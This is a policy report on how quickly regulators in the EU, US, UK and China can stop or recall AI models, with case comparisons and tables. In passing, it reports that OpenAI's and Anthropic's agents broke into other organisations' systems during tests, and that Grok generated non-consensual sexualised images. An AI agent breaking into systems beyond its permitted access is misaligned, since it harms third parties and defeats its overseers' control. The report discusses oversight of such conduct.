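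The text also sets no maximum duration for an interim measure and no date for reviewing it. It allows such measures "before opening proceedings" but has no rule for what happens afterward, so opening a case promptly might make it harder for the Commission to order an emergency stop later. Nor is there a penalty for defying an interim order, since Article 101 covers providers that ignore a measure under Article 93 but does not refer to interim measures. The Commission would probably have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement or repeat its demand under Article 93.

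### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly ordered or requested the withdrawal of any model. Its first formal step was to send information requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). The requests went to over 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

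The Commission has been more willing to talk about recalling AI models than to start a recall. On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

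OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into other organisations' systems during tests, handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised in October. On December 6, more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers. Citing Bloomberg, the article added that formal proceedings might open in December or January. Such proceedings concern fines. The Commission can ask for a recall without opening them, so their absence is not what has kept the models online.

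This is weak evidence of how fast the EU would move in an emergency. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, because it exempts research. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That dispute would not arise over a fault in a model already in public use, and the Commission would have a stronger reason to hurry.

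The months of correspondence fit the AI Office's stated preferences. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers where these are not sufficient. The dialogues are regular discussions with providers, less formal than the structured dialogue before a recall request. This approach suits slow problems, such as a poor risk assessment, because the office learns more from a cooperative company, but it works badly in an emergency unless the office has decided in advance when to end the discussions and use its formal powers.

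The office also has few staff for this work. Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can write an interim order in a day, but it may not have the capacity to check a technical report at the same time.

### AI systems under national authorities

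National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, use a different procedure for AI systems, such as hiring tools or medical chatbots. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it.

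Article 79 has firmer deadlines than the route for models. In the version before the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, the company has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter period. The authority may also set a much shorter deadline. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from its national market. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

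The national ban applies during the three months, so that period delays a stop less than it seems to. The evaluation, which has no deadline, is likely to be the slower part. People can also keep using the system for three weeks if the company takes its full 15 working days to act, unless the authority has set a shorter period.

The Omnibus has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so authorities have much less to enforce for now. Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, but an authority can use it to demand a withdrawal only if a system violates the Act. Until the postponed duties start, an authority has to rely mainly on the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of a fault might violate neither, although other laws, such as those on discrimination, would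 still apply.

Many countries were also slow to prepare. 高 reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The AI Office may supervise some of the most widely used systems instead. The Omnibus, as Christoph described it in May while the EU was still negotiating it, would make the office the only supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Commission would then not have to coordinate national authorities in an emergency involving these systems, but the office, which is already short of staff, would have more work.

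### The United States

The US government stopped Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an export-control letter. There was no federal law on recalling AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has the broadest power of any agency to act on an ordinary fault in a deployed model. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

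The FTC cannot order an emergency stop by itself. Under section 13(b) of the same law, it can ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The court considers the FTC's chance of winning and weighs the interests on both sides. If the court grants the order before the FTC has filed its own administrative complaint, the order lapses unless the FTC files one within the period the court sets, which is at most 20 days. A court can act within days when the evidence is clear, but a large AI company would probably contest the facts, and judges might hesitate to cut off millions of users over a disputed technical finding.

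Section 5 works well against a company that made false claims about its safeguards or whose chatbot harms its users. It works less well if criminals use a model to attack a third party, because the FTC would have to show that the provider's own conduct was unfair. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), but a subpoena only collects evidence and doesn't stop a model from running.

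Once a case ends, the FTC can go further and have a model deleted or its use banned. In a 2021 settlement, it made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both settlements came after full investigations, so such measures would not help in the first weeks of an emergency.

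State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the court can issue a temporary order while the case continues. A state may move faster than the federal government, and several can sue at once. But a provider might respond to a state court's order by blocking only that state's users, who could get around the block by hiding their location.

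SB 53 contains no recall power, so a developer could meet all of its reporting duties and still keep a faulty model online. The law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for instance, fails to report an incident or follow its own safety framework.

#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a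 month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

Outside auditors could shorten the time it takes to notice a fault. But the Accord is voluntary, so it cannot give an agency the power to issue a stop order, and a company that keeps its model online against the government's wishes breaks no statute. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to go to court, as in any other case. The Accord's commitments do not cover developers that have not signed it, including the makers of Chinese open-weight models.

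#### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals would let the federal government block dangerous advanced AI models. As of December 4, 2026, none of them was law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws.

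Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator using it might have to show that a model is dangerous without pointing to a rule that the developer broke. In a routine case, that would be harder than proving a violation, but it would let the regulator act against a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule. The EU's urgent procedure doesn't allow this, because it requires an infringement even if the danger is plain.

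Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Stopping a model is least disruptive at that point because nobody depends on it yet. However, approval cannot catch a fault that appears only in use, such as a jailbreak that someone discovers three days after release. For such faults, the power to block a model after release would matter more, as would how quickly the regulator could use it.

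The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help faults get noticed sooner than any reporting deadline would. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in March 2027, they would not apply until September 2028.

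Congress has little time left to pass any of the three bills. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that it has not passed by then.

### The United Kingdom and China

Under sections 149 and 150 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK's data protection regulator can issue an enforcement notice that bans a company from processing personal data in a certain way. A notice normally takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed, but if the regulator explains why the matter is urgent, the company may have to comply after 24 hours. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. However, the regulator must point to a breach of data protection law. It could act against a chatbot that leaks its users' conversations, but might not be able to stop a model that helps people write malware.

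The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the UK media regulator, ask a court for an interim order against an online service before it has established a violation. Ofcom must show that the service is probably breaking its duties and that the risk to people in the UK is too serious for it to wait. The order binds other companies, such as payment firms, app stores or internet access providers, so it can work even if a foreign provider ignores Ofcom. The Act regulates services, not models, so the same model may be covered in one product but not in another.

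China's main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies. Despite the title, these are general rules, not temporary orders against a company. Under Article 21, if no other law or regulation supplies a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider and order it to correct a violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The article doesn't require a court order or set a number of days for any step, so the authorities have much more freedom over timing than the FTC does.

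For services from abroad, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration tell the relevant institutions to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking access from within China. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An order to suspend a public chatbot would therefore not by itself stop a company from running the same weights internally.

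### The powers compared

The EU's law applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, but recalling a leading American model could prompt the US to threaten retaliation. The Next Web reported that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission would have to weigh that risk while the model was still running. The British and Chinese powers to block access from within the country depend less on the provider's cooperation, although users can get around a block.

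The table covers powers in force in December 2026, except for the last row. The penalties for AI systems come from Article 99 of the AI Act.

| Power | Trigger | Steps before an order | Time limits | Penalty | Reach over foreign providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act, Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Hearing unless urgent; dialogue optional | At least 10 working days for the hearing; none for the decision | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider offering the model in the EU |
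| EU: interim measures against a model (procedural rules, Article 5(3)) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Decision before fine proceedings open | None | No specific penalty; fine for the underlying infringement | Same |
| EU: national action against an AI system (AI Act, Article 79) | A risk and a violation of the Act | Evaluation, then an order to correct, withdraw or recall | At most 15 working days to comply, in the version before the Omnibus | For most companies, up to 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; up to 3% or €15 million for most other violations | Companies supplying the system in the EU |
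| US: court order at the FTC's request (FTC Act, section 13(b)) | Reason to believe that a practice is unfair or deceptive | Application to a federal court | At most 20 days to file an administrative complaint after the order | Contempt of court | Foreign conduct that foreseeably injures people in the US; hard to enforce without assets there |
| US: court order at a state's request | Violation of state consumer law | Application to a court | Vary by state | Varies; up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law | Companies doing business in the state |
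| UK: enforcement notice (Data Protection Act 2018) | Breach of data protection law | Notice with reasons | At least 24 hours to comply if urgent | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Companies offering services to people in the UK |
| UK: interim court order (Online Safety Act 2023) | Probable breach and a risk too serious to wait | Application to a court by Ofcom | None fixed | Contempt of court for companies that the order binds | Works through intermediaries that the court can reach |
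| China: suspension of a service (Interim Measures, Article 21) | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Order to correct, unless the case is serious | The authority sets them | Suspension; fines under other laws | Blocking under Article 20 |
| US: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals (not law) | A dangerous model | Evaluation by a new regulator | 18 months before most SAFE AI measures start | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

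## How quickly interim measures against online services have worked

In 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority issued an order that took the service offline. In 2026 the European Commission took almost eight months to order Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. Both orders were interim measures, and companies began to respond to both within days. Most of the difference in timing came from what the law required each authority to do before issuing an order.

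### The legal test and the right to be heard

To impose an interim measure, an authority usually has to show that the company has probably broken a rule and that waiting for a final decision would risk serious harm. Under EU competition law, the European Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition", according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a less strict test, which requires an apparent infringement and a risk of serious, but not necessarily irreparable, damage to users.

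US federal courts require more of a plaintiff, which must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the order would not harm the other side more than it protects the plaintiff, and that the order is in the public interest. EU data protection authorities have the most freedom. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them temporarily limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, and the provision granting this power has no separate test of urgency.

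Hearing the company often takes longer than applying the test. In an EU competition case, the Commission first sends the company a "statement of objections", which sets out its preliminary findings in writing. The company can then examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing, as the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* explains. These steps protect users as well as the company, because an authority that has misread the evidence may discover its mistake before it cuts off their access. Some laws let an authority act first and hear the company afterward, as Italy did when it stopped ChatGPT.

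### The dates

Among the services in the table, TikTok Lite is a slimmed-down version of the video app TikTok, DeepSeek is a Chinese chatbot, and Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

| Case | Trigger | Warning or request | Order | First effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, March 20, 2023 | None | March 30, 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users on March 31 | Access returned on April 28, 2023 |
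| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | Launch in France and Spain, April 2024 | April 22, 2024 | None needed | TikTok suspended the rewards on April 24 | Permanent withdrawal, binding from August 5, 2024 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | The app's sudden popularity, January 2025 | January 28, 2025 | January 30, 2025 | The app left Italian app stores on January 29 | No end date in the order |
| WhatsApp, Italy | New terms, October 15, 2025 | November 2025 | December 22, 2025 | Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban | The Commission's case has covered Italy since April 15, 2026 |
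| WhatsApp, rest of the EU | New terms, October 15, 2025 | February 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Meta had five working days to comply | Final decision, or June 2029 at the latest |
| Grok, Indonesia | Sexualised images, late December 2025 | Early January 2026 | January 10, 2026 | Block on the same day | Conditional return on February 1, 2026 |
| Grok, Malaysia | Sexualised images, late December 2025 | January 3, 2026 | January 11, 2026 | Block on the same day | Access returned on January 23, 2026 |
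| OpenAI, Florida | Lawsuit, June 1, 2026 | Not applicable | None by early December 2026 | None | Motion of September 28, 2026 still open |

### Companies that switched the service off themselves

On March 20, 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' chats and the payment details of some subscribers. On March 30, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, the lack of an age check, and doubts about whether OpenAI had any legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models.

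This order was unusually quick for two reasons. The Garante's president issued it alone under a rule for urgent cases, and the full board only had to confirm it at its next meeting. OpenAI also had no European headquarters at the time. If it had had one in Ireland, as many American technology companies do, the Irish regulator would normally have led the case, and Italy would have needed a special urgency procedure to act by itself.

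OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. On April 11 the Garante listed the changes it wanted and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make most of them. ChatGPT returned on April 28 with a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. The full investigation lasted until late 2024, so the interim order secured these changes more than a year earlier than a final decision would have. But the order prevented none of the harm from the leak that had prompted it, because OpenAI had fixed the leak before the Garante acted.

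TikTok suspended the rewards program in its TikTok Lite app before the European Commission had ordered it to. The program let users earn points toward shopping vouchers by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission suspected that it was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched it without the risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act. On April 17, 2024, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings, announced that it intended to suspend the program, and gave TikTok two days to argue against the suspension. TikTok suspended the program itself on the second day.

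Suspending the rewards scheme was a small concession for TikTok, because the scheme was a new feature in two countries and the main app was unaffected. On August 5, the Commission bound TikTok to its commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. For the 103 days before that, the suspension was voluntary, so TikTok could have ended it without breaking an order.

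### What the Italian ban did to programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate that Italian programmers' output fell by about half at the start of the ChatGPT ban comes from a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the unaffected group, programmers in other European countries, from the change in the affected one:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

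In an invented example, Italian output falls from 10 units to 5 while output elsewhere falls from 10 to 9. The estimated effect of the ban is −4, because Italian output would presumably have fallen by one unit without it. The method works only if output in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, which is easier to believe over a few days than over several months.

The drop in output lasted two business days, presumably the Monday and Tuesday after the Garante published its order on a Friday. Output then recovered even though ChatGPT stayed blocked for more than three weeks, so the disruption affected about two of the ban's 17 Italian business days.

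Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the rise in the use of tools that bypass blocks by comparing Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose Google searches and Tor use had closely followed Italy's before the ban. They concluded that users quickly found ways around the block and that the effort of doing so caused the temporary loss of output.

The drop seems too large for the ban alone to explain. ChatGPT was four months old, and many programmers did not yet use it for work. Even if 30% of the Italian programmers had relied on it and all of them had stopped working completely, total output would have fallen by only 30%. Some of the measured drop was probably due to chance or some other event in those two days. The same researchers' later paper, which used daily data on over 36,000 GitHub users, found gains among less experienced users but lower productivity on routine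 tasks among experienced ones.

The evidence of circumvention is more useful to a regulator, even without a figure for coverage. If ordinary programmers regained access within two days, a one-country block would probably delay a determined criminal for even less time. Users in Italy also had a legal alternative, because Microsoft's Bing still offered a chatbot based on an OpenAI model.

### Access blocked against the company's will

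DeepSeek responded to the Garante differently. On January 28, 2025, shortly after its app had become one of the most downloaded in the world, the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind it 20 days to say what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied almost immediately that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and, without waiting for the 20 days to pass, ordered them on January 30 to stop processing Italian users' data.

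DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on January 29, apparently by the company's own choice. This ended new downloads, but people who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it, and the website stayed reachable at first. OpenAI, by contrast, had blocked Italian users from its own servers. A company that rejects the regulator's authority has no reason to block users itself, so the regulator has to go through app stores and internet providers, each of which can block only one route to the service.

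Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok through internet providers. In late December 2025, users of X began asking the chatbot to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days up to January 8, or about 270,000 a day. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11. The blocks were fast by regulators' standards, but they came after the estimated three million images had been made.

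Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent warning notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8. It concluded from the replies that the companies were relying mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days after Malaysia. None of the three governments blocked X, so people there could still see images that users elsewhere had made. Anyone with a VPN could also get around the block on the chatbot.

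xAI changed the product while the blocks were in force. On January 9, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It is hard to credit the Asian blocks with this change. The British regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one on January 14. Larger markets may have worried the company more.

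Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X introduced the new safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, on condition that X kept its written promises. Reuters journalists tested Grok at about the same time and still got sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent. The blocks therefore secured commitments and a partial repair, but both governments gave up their main source of pressure before independent tests had shown that the fault was gone.

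The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok on January 26, 15 days after the Malaysian block. Neither the Commission nor Ofcom ordered an immediate stop that month. X has large businesses in the EU and the UK, so both regulators could count on it to answer their letters, which made a formal investigation more realistic for them than for Indonesia. Without an order to stop, Europeans relied on the company's own changes in the meantime.

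### Eight months to reopen WhatsApp

The Meta case is a useful guide to how a European authority acts against a large technology company that contests every step, although it concerns harm to competition and the authorities wanted to keep AI services available. On October 15, 2025, Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from the API that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only assistant there. According to the Italian Competition Authority, the ban applied immediately to new services and from January 15, 2026 to services already on WhatsApp.

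Italy acted quickly because its competition authority was already investigating Meta. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms* reports that the investigation began on July 22, 2025, over the decision to pre-install Meta AI in WhatsApp. When Meta changed its WhatsApp business terms, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) only had to widen that case. On December 22 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy (*A576*, 2025), 68 days after Meta had announced them but 24 days before the assistants already on WhatsApp would have lost access. An order is most likely to prevent harm when a company announces a change in advance, but faults in AI models come without such notice.

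The Commission took 237 days. It opened proceedings on December 4, after 50 days, and 67 days later, on February 9, it sent the statement of objections described in the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026). It spent the remaining 120 days hearing Meta and responding to what Meta did next.

Meta replied on March 2. Two days later it replaced the ban with a fee, which put part of the Commission's case out of date. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said rivals could not afford to keep paying it (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*). But Meta had a right to comment on this finding too, so the Commission sent a second statement on April 15 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Faces Risk of EU Restrictions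 Over WhatsApp AI Concern*, 2026). In May Meta offered one month of free access (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission issued the order on June 9, 97 days after Meta introduced the fee.

The Commission would have spent some of those 97 days drafting the decision anyway. Even so, the sequence suggests that the provider of a faulty AI model could delay an order by releasing a partial fix just before each decision, so that the regulator has to test the model and hear the company again. The Commission's eventual order was harder to evade because it required Meta to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025. A regulator could similarly order a provider to return to an earlier version of a model, if that version is known to be safe.

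Meta had five working days, until June 16, to comply with the EU order. Within two days, the AI assistant Poke said it would return to WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). ChatGPT returned on July 13 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*), 34 days after the order, though OpenAI may have needed some of that time to prepare its own service.

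For assistants already on WhatsApp, the harm began on January 15, and the deadline for ending it fell 152 days later. By the formula from the first section, an order with that delay averts about 15% of the harm, given a period of 180 days and a coverage of 0.98. This still counts as fast in competition law, and the law firm Steptoe's commentary *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the proceedings as having developed rapidly.

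If Meta had defied the order, the Commission could have fined it up to 10% of its annual turnover and added daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The AI Act does not expressly let the Commission impose such daily penalties on model providers, so they would have less reason to obey quickly.

Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) described the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can suspend it if the company asks. The court did so in 2001, after the Commission had ordered the data company IMS Health to license its way of organising pharmaceutical sales data. *A rare show of force*, a commentary by the law firm Houthoff,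 suggests that this defeat contributed to almost two decades in which the Commission imposed no interim measures in competition cases. It next did so in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom. The Commission has used the power only three times in 25 years, so it has little practice to draw on in an emergency.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

American authorities usually have to persuade a judge to order interim measures, and Florida's case against OpenAI shows how long it can take before a judge considers the question. The Florida Attorney General sued on June 1, 2026, accusing OpenAI of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and of contributing to violence, suicide and addiction. The case then moved to federal court, and by September 10, more than three months after the complaint, the courts had decided only where to hear it. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against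 OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), a federal judge returned the case to the state courts because the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law.

On September 28 Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. As reported by Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state wanted the court to:

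- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop it from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner and its habit of prolonging conversations

Only the ban on minors would have stopped anyone from using a deployed model. The first request concerned models that did not exist yet, and the others would have changed how OpenAI runs and advertises ChatGPT. To support the motion, Uthmeier cited incidents including the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach. These involved agents in OpenAI's internal tests, so they supported the request about new models better than the one about minors.

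Florida argued in its motion that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), OpenAI answered that it wanted policies for the whole industry, not one company. The article also reports that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This made the state's first request look less urgent, since a court is reluctant to forbid something a company has already stopped doing. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

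No ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December, more than nine weeks after the state filed it. Judges can rule much faster. In October 2024 a federal judge in Florida heard both sides of an unrelated dispute and issued a temporary restraining order the same day. This is easier when the case depends on a legal question and the facts are simple. Walker and Lotz first called Florida's request an "emergency" injunction, then corrected this to "temporary". The state itself had waited almost three weeks after the case returned to state court before filing the request.

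Florida may also lose its case against OpenAI. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier a temporary injunction against Snapchat because the Florida law restricting minors' social media accounts was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The judge said such an order required a "substantial likelihood of success" (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions*). The OpenAI case relies on an older consumer protection law that is less vulnerable to this objection. But a ban on minors using a chatbot would restrict what they can read and say, so OpenAI would probably raise the same constitutional argument.

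### Whether a threat works faster than an order

The TikTok case supports negotiation over formal powers more than the others do, because the company gave in two days after the Commission announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. Meta made its first concession 23 days after the Commission's first statement of objections, and the Commission found the concession worthless. A restriction on Grok followed within six days of Malaysia's first notice, but it still let paying users make the images. DeepSeek's app left the Italian stores a day after the Garante's questions, but the company rejected the regulator's authority.

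Orders also worked quickly once issued. OpenAI cut off access in Italy within about a day, the Asian blocks took effect on the day of the decision, and Meta had five working days to comply. Threats are faster mainly because an authority can make one before finishing the steps that an order requires. Where the law lets the authority postpone those steps, as in the ChatGPT case, a threat saves almost no time.

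The comparison is also biased towards threats, because a company that gives in to a threat never receives an order. Orders therefore go mostly to companies that have already decided to resist, and these would have been slow to comply under either approach.

Whether a company gives in to the threat of an order depends on how soon it expects the order. Suppose that a feature earns €1 million a day and that giving in early would save the company €20 million in fines, legal costs and bad publicity. The company gains by holding out if it expects the order in more than 20 days. It would earn €120 million from the feature in the 120 days that passed between the Commission's first statement of objections and its order against Meta, so it would hold out. TikTok had only two days to reply, so it had much less to lose by giving in.

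An authority that relies on threats therefore needs a draft order and supporting evidence ready before it contacts the company, so that it can act on the threat quickly. It also needs a way to make a voluntary suspension binding, because the company can otherwise end it without notice. Without a formal decision, nobody outside the negotiations can check whether the evidence justified the suspension or challenge it in court.

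## Emergency orders in aviation, road transport and cybersecurity

US airlines ground their planes within hours of an emergency order, and federal agencies have had to disconnect software overnight. Regulators in these fields already know the operators and how to reach them, so an order takes effect quickly, though deciding to issue one can take months.

The table shows the two delays separately. Cruise was a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, Orion is a program for monitoring computer networks, and CrowdStrike is a security company.

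| Case | First sign of the fault | Order | Time to decide | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Crash, October 29, 2018 | March 13, 2019 | 135 days | Hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9 | Panel blowout, January 5, 2024 | January 6, 2024 | About a day | Hours |
| Cruise | Crash, October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | 22 days | Order effective at once |
| SolarWinds Orion | Hack made public, December 13, 2020 | December 13, 2020 | Hours | Agencies had until noon the next day to confirm |
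| CrowdStrike update | Computers crashing, July 19, 2024 | None; the company withdrew the update | 78 minutes | About ten days for nearly all machines |

### Two groundings of Boeing planes

In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. In both planes, a faulty sensor reading had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

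The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), planes already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing but not take off again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) counted around three dozen in the air at the time of the announcement, so airlines had complied by the time those flights landed.

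Almost all of the delay came before the order. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. According to Business Jet Traveler, it warned that faulty sensor data could force the plane into a dive. The directive required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, a measure that depended on pilots reacting correctly within seconds. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, the FAA's own risk analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency continued to rely on the pilot instructions until the second crash.

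The FAA also depended on Boeing to explain the MCAS software. According to The Columbian's account of a government watchdog's report, Boeing played down the software in its briefings, and FAA engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash.

The FAA's three-day delay in grounding the plane after the second crash is more controversial. Regulators in dozens of countries acted sooner (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA engineers had recommended a grounding soon after the crash. They had estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, but officials did not act on the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data and had not gone through managerial review (The Week, *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*). AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review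 Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* is milder, saying that the FAA was waiting for better data and did not override its staff. The two accounts differ mainly in tone, since both say that the FAA had a warning and considered the evidence too weak.

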